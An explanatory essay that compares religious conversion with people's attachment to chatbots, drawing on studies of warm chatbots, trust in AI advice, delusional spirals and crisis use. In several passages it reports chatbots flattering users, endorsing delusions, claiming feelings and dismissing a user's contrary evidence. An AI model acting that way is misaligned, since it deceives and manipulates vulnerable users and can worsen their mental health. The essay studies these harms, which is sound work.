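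Saying that you feel sad takes little effort, so the researchers added a test that took up participants' time. At the end, they told people that the servers would shut down and let them either say goodbye to the AI or finish immediately. 44 per cent said goodbye, although they earned nothing for the extra time. The odds of saying goodbye were about twice as high after a month as after a single session, but the researchers had not randomly assigned people to one or the other. On average, people did not say goodbye more often to the relationship-seeking versions than to the avoiding ones, partly because they also said goodbye fairly often to the coldest version. The clearest evidence for attachment is therefore still what people said they felt.

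People became most attached to the moderately friendly version, and the most intense one put them off. Kirk and colleagues also scored 100 models released from 2023 to 2025 and found that newer ones were more relationship-seeking. The typical 2025 model scored a little over halfway between the unsteered Llama and the moderate version, so the version that produced the most attachment was not far from the chatbots people already used.

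The trial offers little support for the lasting relief that Galanter described. The warmer versions slightly improved people's mood during conversations, but less so as the month went on, and they had no detectable effect on depression, anxiety, loneliness or general well-being. People who discussed emotional matters ended the month in marginally worse emotional health than those who discussed policy. Chatbots seem able to make people want more contact without making them feel much better, which would give chatbots a weaker hold on users than the church had on its members. People in greater distress may get more from the contact, and average results from a general sample could obscure this.

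Another month-long study suggests that some of the bond comes from the users themselves. Hwang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How AI Companionship Develops*, surveyed 303 people who already used AI companions and had 110 of them talk to a generic chatbot once a week for four weeks. Participants saw the chatbot differently from their own companions at first, but their perceptions of the two began to converge from the third week. How they saw their own companion strongly predicted how they saw the new one. The convergence was quick for a generic chatbot used once a week, though it might take longer for people new to AI companions.

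Isolation may make such bonds more likely. *The User-In-Context Framework* (2026), a review of how people respond to chatbots, cites a study in which users of the companion app Replika could become attached to it when they were distressed and isolated and it supported them. The review also describes a 2026 survey in which more attached people had greater well-being but a less clear sense of who they were. The latter finding is relevant because conversion involves a change of identity. But the survey was taken at a single point in time, so it cannot show whether attachment caused the less clear sense of identity or resulted from it.

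### From attachment to belief

In the relationship-seeking trial, participants' beliefs about AI changed along with their attachment. After a month, people who had used the warmer versions rated AI systems 11 points higher on how conscious they seem, and 4.9 points higher on whether they really are conscious and have feelings. Most still thought AI is not conscious. A single session had no detectable effect a month later on whether people believed AI really is conscious and has feelings.

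This resembles the order of events in the D.P., where people liked the believer before they accepted the belief. But the warmer versions also expressed emotions and claimed to have had experiences, in effect telling participants that the model was conscious. Those claims, rather than affection, may have caused the change. Kirk and colleagues also measured this belief only once, at the end, so it is unknown whether attachment or belief developed first.

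The trial also collected evidence on other beliefs. Participants discussed moral dilemmas with the model each week and, in a separate task, discussed giving part of a £5 bonus to charity. In conversations about policy, the model argued for one side, and participants rated their support before and after. Kirk and colleagues are saving their analysis of moral persuasion and donations for a separate paper, and they do not report whether support for the policies changed. The published results therefore show that attachment and beliefs about AI changed, but not whether attachment made people more willing to adopt the model's moral or political views.

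A warm chatbot may also have less influence than a warm missionary because it may agree with users too readily. When Kirk and colleagues tested the steering vector over a slightly wider range than they used with participants, sycophancy rose from 37 per cent at the coldest setting to 89 per cent at the warmest. Miss Lee did not give up the Divine Precepts to please her friends, but a model that becomes friendlier by agreeing more may strengthen the user's own view before it introduces another.

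People can also accept someone's word because that person has been right before. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (November 2026), Jones, Wong and colleagues tested this kind of trust in four experiments. In the first three, US psychology students answered 30 questions about subjects such as physics, logic and probability, and then discussed five of them with an AI assistant. In the first four discussions, the assistant argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never, depending on the group. In the fifth, it always disagreed with the student. Only some students were told the correct answer after each conversation.

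| Final question | Told the correct answers? | Switched after an assistant that had always been right | Switched after an assistant that had always been wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student was unsure | Yes | 95% | 61% |
| Student was unsure | No | 90% | 89% |
| Student was confident and correct | Yes | 67% | 21% |
| Student was confident and correct | No | 38% | 48% |

An assistant's good record made it more persuasive only when students could see that record. Without feedback, an assistant that had been wrong four times in a row was about as persuasive as one that had been right four times. The bad assistant's advantage in the last row is small enough to be chance. Trust was high from the first question and fell only when students saw mistakes, whereas Jones and colleagues had expected students to start out wary and learn to trust a reliable assistant.

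Moral and religious questions rarely have answers that can be checked, so a person discussing them with a chatbot is mostly in the position of the students without feedback. Those students deferred to the assistant without any time to grow fond of it. A chatbot may therefore need less of a bond than a human missionary does, and in the fourth experiment people did follow AI advisers more often than human ones, 83 per cent of the time against 65. But a student gives up nothing by changing an answer about probability, while Merwin and his friends had to accept that the world was about to end. Affection may matter more when the new belief demands more of a person. Jones and colleagues found that flattering the student was the tactic most closely associated with success, which hints that the social side of a conversation matters even on factual questions.

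No published study appears to link attachment to an AI with a lasting change of worldview. The experiments that followed people for months gave them only one conversation with the AI about each subject, which is little time to form a bond. The attachment studies lasted about a month and mainly measured how people felt about the AI. Researchers could test for a link by having warm and cold versions of a model argue for the same unfamiliar outlook for several weeks, then checking a year later what participants believed and how they lived. If both versions made equally good arguments but people kept more of the outlook after talking to the warm one, that would be evidence that the bond has an effect beyond the arguments.

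### Whether chatbots displace other people

The workshops separated guests from their friends, at least for a few days. A chatbot does not physically separate users from their friends, and could weaken those ties only by taking up users' time or by becoming what they turn to first.

Two randomised experiments followed users for four weeks, which is a short time for a friendship to fade, and neither settles whether chatbots weaken people's outside ties. In the relationship-seeking trial, friendlier versions of the AI had no detectable effect on a combined measure of loneliness and contact with friends and family. Both groups in that comparison talked to an AI every weekday, so the result is little evidence about the effect of using a chatbot at all. In the other experiment, by the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI, emotional dependence varied with the subject of the conversations and with whether people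 typed or spoke, according to *The User-In-Context Framework*. Fang and colleagues, who ran the experiment, reported in 2025 that participants who spent more time with the chatbot were lonelier and socialised less with other people. But participants chose how long to spend, and lonely people may have talked to it more.

Surveys suggest that daily use of AI for company is still uncommon in the UK. Before their trial began, Kirk and colleagues found that 33 per cent of participants had used AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support in the past year, but only 4 per cent did so daily. In a UK survey of 750 people published by the Bennett School (2025), about one in 50 had chosen to spend time with an AI companion over a real person. This was roughly 15 respondents, too few to say much about who they were. Such use may be growing, since the Oxford Internet Institute's *UK adults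 increasingly seek emotional support and companionship from AI* (2026) reports that people who use AI increasingly turn to it for personal support.

Friends can contest a new belief only if they know about it. The German immigrant's mother learned of the D.P. only after he had made up his mind. A private chat makes it easy to keep a new belief from friends and family. In the Bennett School survey, about one in five people had at least once followed a chatbot's relationship advice over that of a therapist or trusted friend. They may have done so even though their friendships were healthy.

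Huang, Stodolska and Sultana (2026), in *Emotional Support with Conversational AI*, examined Reddit discussions and found similar reasons for choosing a chatbot. People valued being able to confide anonymously at any time, without feeling judged or burdening anyone. Some used it alongside friends, therapists or religious communities, and others used it instead of them. Reddit users who discuss AI are not typical of everyone who uses it, so the study doesn't show how common either pattern is. It does help explain how a person could keep all their friends but stop talking to them about the questions on which their worldview depends.

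For this reason, counts of friends and hours of socialising probably understate the risk. It would be better to measure whether anyone else knows what the person has been discussing with the chatbot, and whether anyone who knows disagrees. Even if the person keeps the conversations secret, though, a spouse or close friend is likely to notice a total conversion.

### Whether conversion needs a group

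The Unification Church surrounded its guests with people who all appeared to believe the same thing, and Galanter attributed much of the church's effect to the closeness of the group. On this view, even a user who loves a chatbot and tells nobody about it is missing something essential, because the chatbot is only one voice and nobody else confirms that the belief is reasonable.

The D.P.'s history is partial evidence against this objection. Miss Lee won her first converts without an established group around her, although they already knew one another and became fully committed only after she moved in among them. The group seems to have mattered more for turning agreement into action than for starting the change.

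Several AI agents might also imitate a group. Sasaki and Inaba (2025), in *When AI Gets Persuaded, Humans Follow*, had 480 people in Japan discuss healthy eating in a text chat. In the control condition, participants talked only to an AI that tried to persuade them to eat better. In the other conditions, the persuader also tried to convince a second AI, called Yuu. Yuu raised doubts at first. In two conditions it agreed with the persuader in the third of five turns, and in one it never agreed. Before the persuader arrived, some participants had a short, friendly chat with Yuu about everyday habits such as sleep or exercise.

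Participants' attitudes changed more when they saw Yuu persuaded than when they saw it remain unpersuaded, and most when they had chatted with it first. Their acceptance rose at the moment Yuu was persuaded. This resembles, on a small scale, how belief spread through friendships in the D.P., even though the interface told participants that Yuu was a dialogue agent.

The experiment may exaggerate the effect. Before the chat, participants practised judging whether an AI had accepted an argument, which drew their attention to the behaviour that was supposed to influence them. Most people also already agree that they should eat well, so participants were conforming to a view that their families and doctors share, whereas a convert usually has to accept a view that outsiders reject.

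Sasaki and Inaba review earlier studies showing that adding more artificial voices does not reliably make people easier to persuade. In one, participants felt alienated and less persuaded when extra agents all argued for the same side. In experiments with groups of robots, people conformed in some settings but not in others, and in one experiment children conformed while adults tended to resist. Yuu may have worked because it expressed the same doubts as the participant before giving them up, as a fellow recruit might.

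A chatbot acting as a peer can agree with a convert, but it cannot live with them, marry them or lose a job for the cause. People who bond with a chatbot may later look for human companions who can. Huang and colleagues found Reddit users who endorsed one another's reliance on AI for support and others who challenged it. The people someone meets there could therefore either strengthen the new outlook or raise objections that were missing from their private conversations with the chatbot.

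## Long, frequent conversations that build a worldview

In Lofland and Stark's account, newcomers to the D.P. became convinced of its doctrine by using it to explain everyday events. In *Becoming Believers*, Smith and Stewart (2011) followed five recruits through a similar process in a spiritualist association, whose members believe that the dead speak to the living through mediums. One of the researchers openly took part for 18 months. The group met weekly for two to three hours, which comes to roughly 200 hours over that period.

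The recruits started channelling spirits before they believed in it. They first watched the leader do it, then had to try it themselves in a candlelit circle, whether or not they felt a spirit was present. The leader discussed what the messages meant but never whether they were real. Because the recruits spoke for the spirits, they supplied much of the content themselves and heard their own hopes and opinions presented as wisdom from the dead.

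They also learned to interpret ordinary events this way. The leader once credited her spirit guide with her decision not to travel with a man who then crashed his car. When a guide's information turned out to be false, the mistake was explained away as the guides' test of the recruits' trust. One woman accepted this and concluded that she had passed. A man who heard the same explanation said he was tired of being deceived.

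Smith and Stewart eventually counted the woman and one other recruit as converts. Two more accepted some of the beliefs and took part occasionally. The man left, still believing in spirits but not in the messages. The paper is inconsistent about the second convert, whom it earlier describes as dropping out because she could not reach her dead mother. All five had joined hoping to find more to life, so the study is better evidence of how people adopt a worldview than of how often they do.

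### How a chatbot could do the same

*Technological folie à deux* (Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues, 2026) describes how a chatbot and a user could build up a belief together. Suppose a user mentions that their colleagues went to lunch without them. The chatbot agrees that this sounds deliberate and suggests a motive. The user takes this as a knowledgeable second opinion, becomes more certain, and starts to notice other slights. When they report these, the chatbot treats the plot as established and fits the new details into it.

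The chatbot agrees so readily partly because of how companies train it. People rate sample replies, and the company adjusts the model to produce more replies like the highly rated ones. People tend to like being told they are right, so the model learns to be sycophantic. Vague suspicions may be especially easy to encourage. *The Psychogenic Machine* (Yeung, Dalmasso and colleagues, 2025) tested chatbots on simulated users with increasingly delusional ideas, and found that the chatbots reinforced hints of a delusion more readily than open statements of one.

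A belief discussed earlier in a conversation can shape later replies because a chatbot processes the whole conversation again before each one. Many products also store facts about the user and add them to later conversations. A friend might forget last month's theory or grow tired of it, but a chatbot can return to it in detail at any hour if its context (the amount of text it can process at once) is long enough.

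*Characterizing the spiral* (Augustin, Pollak and Morrin, 2026) recounts a case that resembles the way spiritualists read events. A man asked ChatGPT to look for hidden messages in a receipt for Chinese food. According to press reports, it claimed to find references to his mother, an ex-girlfriend, intelligence agencies and a demonic symbol. When his mother got angry at him for switching off a shared printer, the chatbot suggested that she was reacting like someone protecting a surveillance device.

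### A model of the feedback loop

Dohnány and colleagues tested their idea by having two copies of GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, talk to each other. One copy played the employee whose colleagues had left them out of lunch, and the researchers varied how paranoid the employee was. The other played a chatbot in one of six styles, which ranged from reinforcing paranoia to asking questions. They ran 300 ten-turn conversations, and another copy of the model rated the paranoia in every message from 1 to 10.

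The simulation has no explicit rule for updating beliefs, since each copy wrote its next message after reading the conversation so far. The researchers estimated the influence afterwards, using regressions that predicted each speaker's paranoia from the other's previous message. The coefficient was 0.374 from chatbot to user and 0.450 from user to chatbot. The regressions also took account of how paranoid the speaker already was. Leaving out the other controls, they amount to two rules:

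- User's next level = *p* × user's last level + 0.374 × chatbot's last level
- Chatbot's next level = *p* × chatbot's last level + 0.450 × user's latest level

Here *p* is the share of their own previous paranoia that each speaker carries forward. Dohnány and colleagues do not give its value, so this example uses invented values for *p* and the starting level. Paranoia is measured in points above its level in a calm conversation, and the user starts at 2.

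| Exchange | User (*p* = 0.8) | Chatbot (*p* = 0.8) | User (*p* = 0.5) | Chatbot (*p* = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | 0.9 | 2.0 | 0.9 |
| 2 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 1.3 | 1.1 |
| 3 | 2.1 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 1.0 |
| 4 | 2.6 | 2.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 5 | 3.1 | 3.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |

For example, when *p* is 0.8, the user's second message scores 0.8 × 2.0 + 0.374 × 0.9, or about 1.9. Paranoia dips slightly, then climbs on both sides. When *p* is 0.5, it fades, even though the user and chatbot influence each other just as strongly. With these coefficients, paranoia spirals when *p* is above about 0.59 and fades when it is below. A spiral therefore requires both mutual influence and enough carryover from each speaker's previous message, which is why memory and long contexts matter.

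The chatbot's influence matters too. If *p* is 0.8 but the chatbot has no effect on the user, the user's paranoia falls to 0.8 by the fifth message instead of rising to 3.1.

A simulation like this can show that a model's replies become more paranoid as the messages it receives become more paranoid, but not that people would react as the simulated employee did. The researchers instructed one copy of the model to act paranoid and some versions of the other copy to encourage it, and they used the same model to rate the results.

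In *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026) simulated a user who weighs evidence perfectly and found that even this user could become confident in a false belief by talking to a sycophantic chatbot. Restricting the chatbot to true statements made this less common but did not prevent it, presumably because the chatbot could still select facts that supported the user's theory.

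### Transcripts from 19 users

The best evidence about real conversations comes from a Stanford-led study by Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026), *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*. They collected chat logs from 19 people, recruited through a survey of users who felt that a chatbot had harmed them, a support group called the Human Line Project, and referrals from journalists. The researchers left out logs with no sign of delusions, so the study can describe what happens during a spiral but can't estimate how often spirals occur.

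The logs contain 391,562 messages. After reading samples, the team drew up 28 codes for things a user or chatbot might do, such as claiming to be conscious or expressing suicidal thoughts. A Google model applied the codes to every message, and the team checked its labels on 20 messages per code against the majority view of three human raters.

| What the model flagged | Average share of the speaker's messages | Flagged messages in the check that raters confirmed |
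|---|---|---|
| Chatbot affirmed or encouraged the user | 65% | 15 of 18 |
| Chatbot attributed grand significance to the user or their ideas | 37.5% | 4 of 13 |
| Chatbot endorsed a delusion | 29.4% | 9 of 12 |
| Chatbot claimed or implied feelings or consciousness | 21.2% | 13 of 14 |
| User endorsed a delusion | 15.5% | 8 of 12 |

The figure for grand significance is probably much too high, since raters rejected most of the flagged messages they checked. The figures for affirmation and claims of feeling are more reliable. Chatbots claimed to have feelings in all but one of the logs, and every user at some point treated the chatbot as sentient. But the study has no comparison group, so it is unclear how much more often these chatbots affirmed their users than chatbots do in ordinary conversations.

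Some users had the daily and hourly contact that Lofland and Stark thought a total convert needed. The most active exchanged 121,415 messages with chatbots over 583 days, or about 208 a day counting both sides. Conversations went on more than twice as long after a message expressing romantic interest. Romance may have kept people talking, or people who were already absorbed may have been more likely to express it.

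Several users acted on their new beliefs. One tried to found a church and wrote at length as a prophet, and another planned a wedding with a character the chatbot was playing. A third decided to tell space agencies about a way to see into the future. One user, who came to believe that OpenAI was committing genocide against sentient AIs and felt they had to kill its employees, died by suicide while messaging the chatbot. Stanford University's *When AI relationships trigger ‘delusional spirals’* adds that others lost relationships and careers.

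Ties to other people did not always help. One user showed the chatbot articles and accounts from people they knew that contradicted its claims to be sentient. The user had listened to these people, but the chatbot dismissed the evidence and persuaded the user that they were in danger because of what they had discovered.

When a chatbot's memory failed, some users preserved the belief themselves. One asked the chatbot for a ritual message that would restore its personality, then pasted the message into many new conversations, refining it each time. The chatbot told this user that the message had caused "emergent behavior". Starting a new conversation will therefore not stop the chatbot from reinforcing the belief if the user carries over material from the old one.

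Among the messages whose model is known, most came from GPT-4o, which is now an old model. But *DelusionEval* (2026) reports that newer chatbots still behave in ways typical of these spirals when they continue conversations from 18 users' transcripts.

### Who sustained the delusions

In *The Dynamics of Delusion*, Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026) examined who was influencing whom by fitting a statistical model to essentially the same conversations. In their model, each message that endorses a delusion makes later messages more likely to do so, and this effect fades with every turn. They estimated this effect separately for four pathways.

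| Pathway | Strength at first | Turns until half the effect is gone | Average accumulated effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| User to chatbot | 5.68 | 0.46 | 0.24 |
| Chatbot to user | 1.25 | 0.81 | 0.38 |
| User's own earlier messages | 1.01 | 2.40 | 0.39 |
| Chatbot's own earlier messages | 1.25 | 2.52 | 1.09 |

The strengths and accumulated effects are in log-odds, where 1.09 means the odds of a delusional message roughly triple and 0.38 means they rise by about half. Users had a strong effect on the chatbot, but it soon faded. The chatbot's tendency to stay consistent with what it had already written did the most to sustain the delusions. This suggests that a chatbot needs to be able to recover from a bad reply as well as avoid one, because each bad reply becomes part of the input for its later replies.

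The model fitted the data significantly worse when Mehta and colleagues removed the chatbot's influence on the user. This is evidence against the idea that chatbots merely echo delusions that would have developed anyway, but it does not rule it out. For example, a worsening illness could make a user write more delusional messages and also steer the chatbot towards them. The researchers could not test this with an experiment because trying to induce delusions would be unethical.

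Augustin and colleagues suggest that three features of chatbots combine to produce an "amplification spiral". Chatbots copy the user's wording, build new material out of the user's ideas and history, and agree without checking whether any of it is true. Building new material goes beyond sycophancy, because a chatbot can add episodes the user would not have thought of. They present the spiral as a hypothesis. There is evidence for each feature separately, but no one has shown that together they cause delusions.

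*Hallucinating with AI* (Osler, 2025) argues that people can hallucinate together with an AI. It draws on distributed cognition, the view that thinking can extend across a person and the tools they rely on, such as a diary that serves as a memory. A chatbot can introduce errors into this shared thinking. It can also seem like another person who confirms a false belief and helps develop it. Osler does not claim that the chatbot has a mind. If the argument is right, a saved chat history may help sustain the belief, and persuading the user to stop consulting it might help as much as refuting what it contains.

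### Telling delusion from conversion

Other members explained the doctrine to D.P. converts and corrected their mistakes. Most of the Stanford users developed private systems, such as a new branch of mathematics or a personal mysticism, and could check them only with the chatbot.

Conversion also brings social recognition. Fellow believers accept the convert as one of them, and even outsiders who think the belief is absurd can see that the person has joined a group. The user who planned to contact space agencies had no such community and was seeking recognition from strangers.

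Loss of function is a less reliable sign of delusion. Delusions can lead people to lose sleep, work and relationships, but converts also give up jobs and friends, sometimes gladly. A better sign may be that a person can no longer cope with everyday life or consider that they might be mistaken. *Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use* (2026) analysed 185 first- and second-hand reports of harm, and found loss of insight in 40.5 per cent and loss of sleep in 15.7 per cent. The people in these reports had typically used chatbots for about a year.

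A private delusion can also come to resemble a shared doctrine. Of the 102 reports that involved delusions, 46 per cent included a belief that AI is conscious, and about half of the Stanford logs had the same theme. People who separately form similar beliefs can later find one another, as followers of the online movement spiralism have done.

The same feedback loop could occur with beliefs that aren't delusional. A chatbot could help someone interpret their day through an established religion or political ideology, and friends who shared that outlook might then reinforce it. But the transcript evidence comes from people with delusions, and may not apply to people who adopt a religion or ideology this way.

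### Whether the users were already ill

Sceptics argue that the people in these cases were already ill, and that chatbots featured in their delusions as radio and television have in other people's, without necessarily causing them. Yeung and colleagues accept that many of these people had existing mental health conditions. The Stanford logs offer some support, since 15 of the 19 users sent at least five messages that the Google model flagged as mentioning a mental disorder they had or thought they had. But raters confirmed only six of the ten flagged messages they checked, and some users may have been describing problems that began during the spiral.

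Systematic evidence on psychiatric history is lacking. *Rethinking AI Psychosis* (2026) points out that no one knows what diagnosis, if any, most people in reported cases would receive. Of the seven articles on the subject in *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots*, six were conceptual and the other tested chatbots on invented cases.

Augustin and colleagues distinguish people whose existing illness gets worse from previously healthy people who develop new beliefs. They think the second group may have more in common with people drawn into cults than with people who have schizophrenia, which would make their cases more relevant to conversion. One press report describes a 47-year-old man with no history of mental illness who spent more than 300 hours talking to a chatbot, longer than Smith and Stewart's recruits spent in their weekly meetings. Psychiatrists have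 published a case of new psychosis in which the patient relapsed after going back to the chatbot, but the patient had also stopped antipsychotic medication, which could explain the relapse. Augustin and colleagues conclude that no reported case has established that a chatbot caused a delusion.

Both explanations could be partly right. The scoping review describes an account in which psychosis results from vulnerability combined with stress. A chatbot that is available all night could add to the stress by reducing a vulnerable person's sleep and time with other people, even if it never endorsed a delusion.

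Severe cases seem to be rare. Augustin and colleagues cite an analysis of 1.5 million conversations with Claude that found severe distortion of reality in fewer than one in a thousand. They also cite OpenAI's estimate that 0.07 per cent of weekly users show possible signs of psychosis or mania. Neither figure measures how many people a chatbot made ill, because people with psychosis use chatbots too, and some would appear in these counts even if chatbots had no effect on them.

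It would be more informative to know how many people talk to a chatbot for hundreds of hours without coming to harm. AI companies are best placed to find out. Moore and colleagues urge them to share anonymised records with independent researchers, including borderline cases that never led to a complaint.

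## Crisis and strong emotion

Lofland and Stark's converts typically encountered the D.P. religious movement at a turning point in their lives. The usual explanation is that a crisis discredits a person's old assumptions and makes an alternative easier to accept. Strong emotion may then make the alternative feel true before the person has examined it. Chatbots are available at any hour, including during a crisis, but they have no choir, crowd or shared meals. They therefore seem better placed to reach people at a turning point than to produce the excitement of a religious meeting.

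### Whether crisis causes conversion

Most converts can name a crisis that came before their conversion, as Snow and Phillips found in Nichiren Shoshu. To learn whether the crisis contributed to the conversion, researchers also have to question people who did not convert.

In a 1977 study of Catholic Pentecostals, Heirich tested stress as an explanation for conversion against two others, religious upbringing and the influence of other people. Stress was also common in the comparison group, so it explained little about who converted. Personal influence explained more, but mainly among people already looking for religious answers.

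The psychologist Chana Ullman gave emotion a larger role in her 1982 comparison of 40 converts to four religions with 30 believers who had never converted. The converts remembered unhappier childhoods and worse relationships with their fathers, and these emotional histories distinguished the two groups better than any intellectual search for meaning did. *Spiritual Conversion* (Zinnbauer and Pargament, 1998) adds that 80 per cent of the converts in her 1989 book described serious distress, such as despair or doubts about their own worth, in the two years before they converted. But an unhappy childhood can trouble someone for decades without producing a turning point, so her 1982 comparison is better evidence for the long-term tension in Lofland and Stark's model than for crisis.

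Zinnbauer and Pargament's study distinguished stressful events from the feeling of stress. They questioned 130 Christian students at a state university in the American Midwest. Forty said they had undergone a conversion in the past two years, 40 had become more religious without converting, and 50 had not changed. The first two groups described the six months before their change, and the third described the six months before the study. In this table, higher scores are worse.

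| Group | Felt stress, before | Sense of self, before | Sense of self, now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Converts | 32.0 | 58.1 | 43.5 |
| Became more religious without converting | 31.3 | 54.6 | 40.5 |
| No change | 26.8 | 50.0 | 46.1 |

Students whose religion had changed remembered feeling more stress than those whose religion had not. Yet the three groups did not differ significantly on a checklist of 49 stressful experiences common in student life. The students who changed may have been more troubled by similar events, or their new faith may have made them remember the earlier period as more stressful than it was. Even students whose religion had not changed rated their past selves as worse than their present ones, which suggests that memory or growing up accounts for some of the improvement in every group.

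Zinnbauer and Pargament defend the use of memory. They argue that someone who learns what a spiritual life involves may realise that they used to overrate their own, so a rating made at the time would have been mistaken. They cite research on training courses in which people's later judgements of their old abilities matched objective tests better than their original judgements did. This argument is reasonable for skills but less convincing for stress, because people don't become better at judging how anxious they felt in the past.

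The study also provides little evidence about conversion as Lofland and Stark defined it. Every participant was already religious, and Zinnbauer and Pargament excluded ten converts for changing denomination. Most of the remaining converts had probably deepened a worldview they already held. Compared with students who had become more religious without converting, they differed only in reporting a somewhat greater transformation of their lives. The labels also looked unreliable in interviews. One young man who did not consider himself a convert described a sudden connection to God after a friend on his track team died.

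A better test would record people's beliefs before a crisis that affects only some of them. The 2011 earthquake in Christchurch, New Zealand, made this possible because it fell between two waves of a national survey that questions the same people repeatedly. In *Faith after an Earthquake*, Sibley and Bulbulia (2012) found that religious faith rose among people affected by the earthquake while it declined in the rest of the country. Faulty memory cannot explain this result, since people had described their beliefs before the earthquake.

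A crisis can therefore lead some people to change their beliefs. But the New Zealanders who found faith lived in a country full of churches, and many had presumably heard about God since childhood. The earthquake made a familiar religion more attractive to them but did not give them a new worldview. Most people who go through a disaster, a divorce or a lost job never convert to anything. What people turn to in a crisis probably depends a good deal on what is available at the time, so it matters who brings a crisis to a chatbot.

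### Who brings a crisis to a chatbot

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates how many users show signs of severe distress in a given week.

| What OpenAI looked for | Share of weekly users | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Possible signs of an emergency related to psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% (also counts implicit signs and suicidal thoughts) |
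| Possible heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

OpenAI tries to distinguish healthy use from patterns such as an exclusive attachment to the AI at the expense of a person's relationships, well-being or obligations.

These small percentages represent many people. Platformer's *OpenAI maps out the chatbot mental health crisis* put ChatGPT's audience at more than 800 million weekly users. At that size, about 560,000 people a week showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, 1.2 million showed signs of suicidal planning, and 1.2 million seemed unusually attached to ChatGPT. Some people showed more than one sign, so adding these numbers would overstate the total. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) reported more than 900 million weekly users but did not update the percentages.

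OpenAI warns that rare problems are hard to count. Suppose that 5 in 10,000 users were planning suicide, and that a detector caught all 5 but also wrongly flagged 1 in 1,000 of the other users. It would flag about 15 people in 10,000, the same as the 0.15 per cent in the table, but about 10 of them would not be planning suicide. These error rates are invented, and OpenAI does not publish its own. OpenAI's detector must also miss some people who hide their intentions or express them indirectly.

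A larger difficulty for the question of conversion is that none of the three categories identifies people at a turning point in their lives. The table would leave out someone who has just lost a job and asks ChatGPT what to do with the rest of their life, but it might include someone with a long-standing psychotic illness every week, even if nothing in their life had recently changed. The number of people who consult a chatbot at a turning point is probably far higher than any figure in the table, but nobody has published an estimate.

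NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) describes a 29-year-old woman who had left her job as a health policy analyst, spent a summer travelling and begun to look for work. Her attentive parents noticed her anxiety but put it down to the job search. She also had a therapist and a best friend, but she told only ChatGPT about her suicidal thoughts, and she later died.

She did not convert to anything, so her case doesn't show whether a chatbot can change a worldview. It does show that a person with plenty of outside ties may still tell only a chatbot about a crisis. The D.P. had to find people at the right moment, and Miss Lee met only a few of them, whereas people bring their crises to a chatbot themselves.

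Unlike a missionary, ChatGPT has no doctrine that it is supposed to spread. OpenAI trains it to direct people in distress to friends, family and professionals, and to avoid affirming unfounded beliefs that may be related to their distress. OpenAI estimates that an October 2025 update to GPT-5, then the default model, reduced unsatisfactory replies in ordinary use by 65 per cent in conversations about psychosis, mania and suicide, and by about 80 per cent in those involving emotional reliance. Clinicians found that the updated model gave 39 to 52 per cent fewer undesirable replies than GPT-4o in difficult conversations. They agreed with one another only 71 to 77 per cent of the time, so even specialists do not fully agree on what a chatbot should say to someone in crisis.

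The measures also cover only part of the risk. None of OpenAI's three categories would include, for example, a recently divorced man who is sane, has no thoughts of suicide and sees his friends every weekend, but who gradually adopts a political or spiritual outlook he first encountered in late-night conversations with a chatbot. Perhaps they should not include him, since people have always rethought their lives after a divorce, and many are glad they did.

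### Who asks AI for moral guidance

Some people look for a new outlook without having a crisis first. Lofland and Stark's seekers went from one congregation to another looking for answers, and people now look to chatbots as well. Zheng, Law and colleagues note in *In God We Trust, In AI We Ask* that millions of people have used chatbots presented as spiritual guides or even gods. Unlike general assistants, these products offer a particular worldview. Religious authorities have been wary of them. A Catholic website launched an AI "priest" but withdrew its clerical title within two days because of public complaints.

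Zheng and colleagues expected religious people to be more willing than others to ask an ordinary chatbot for moral advice. They surveyed 348 Americans in March 2025 and another 347 that September. In both surveys, people who prayed and attended services more often also asked chatbots for moral advice more often. The correlations were 0.31 and 0.33 (0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one). The pattern held after the researchers adjusted for age, education, income, social status and politics.

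The main reason seems to be that religious people ask for more moral advice in general. Zheng and colleagues calculated how often each person consulted 13 other non-religious sources. In their statistical model, this habit accounted for about 70 per cent of the link between religious practice and asking AI in the first survey, and about 45 per cent in the second. Seeing chatbots as a moral authority accounted for a little over a fifth in both surveys. Believing that moral questions have objective answers made no difference, and a tendency to see chatbots as humanlike added nothing once the model included the other factors.

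An obvious weakness of these results is that the researchers used the same scale for every source, from "never" to "once a day or more", and some people choose high numbers whatever the question. That habit alone would make people who report consulting friends often also report consulting chatbots often. The surveys took place at a single point in time, so they cannot show whether religious practice leads people to ask AI for advice. They also did not record whether anyone followed the advice.

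Zheng and colleagues conclude that chatbots add to other sources of moral advice without replacing them. If so, the people who most often ask AI moral questions, unlike the isolated converts of the D.P., also ask relatives, friends and others who could disagree. In the second survey, religious practice was most strongly linked to asking AI among people with good access to other advice, though this did not hold for the researchers' other measures. But the woman in NPR's report also had other people to ask, and having several advisers protects someone only if they take the same question to more than one of them.

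### How strong emotion keeps people in a group

In the early 1980s, an anthropologist posing as a curious stranger spent a weekend at a Unification Church camp in Northern California and wrote a detailed account of how emotion affects a newcomer. She slept until nine, and the camp served food so often that most of the members looked overweight to her, although she had expected the church to deprive guests of both food and sleep. She found the three daily lectures simplistic and silently noted their flaws. The group sang before and after each lecture, so guests arrived and left in a good mood.

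The rest of the weekend was like a children's holiday. The guests played volleyball and put on a talent show. When she mentioned that she liked to dance, members urged her to choreograph a number for 15 people, gave her about five minutes to do it, and complimented her on it all the next day. She recognised the flattery as a recruiting technique and enjoyed it anyway. One evening, members took turns saying what they had liked best about the day. She had liked the volleyball best but worried that this would sound shallow, so she said she had liked meeting such nice people.

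By Sunday, she thought no better of the church's beliefs than when she arrived. But she had grown fond of two of the women and felt guilty about deceiving them. A friend who had once belonged to the church came to pick her up, and she had to ask him what was supposed to be wrong with it.

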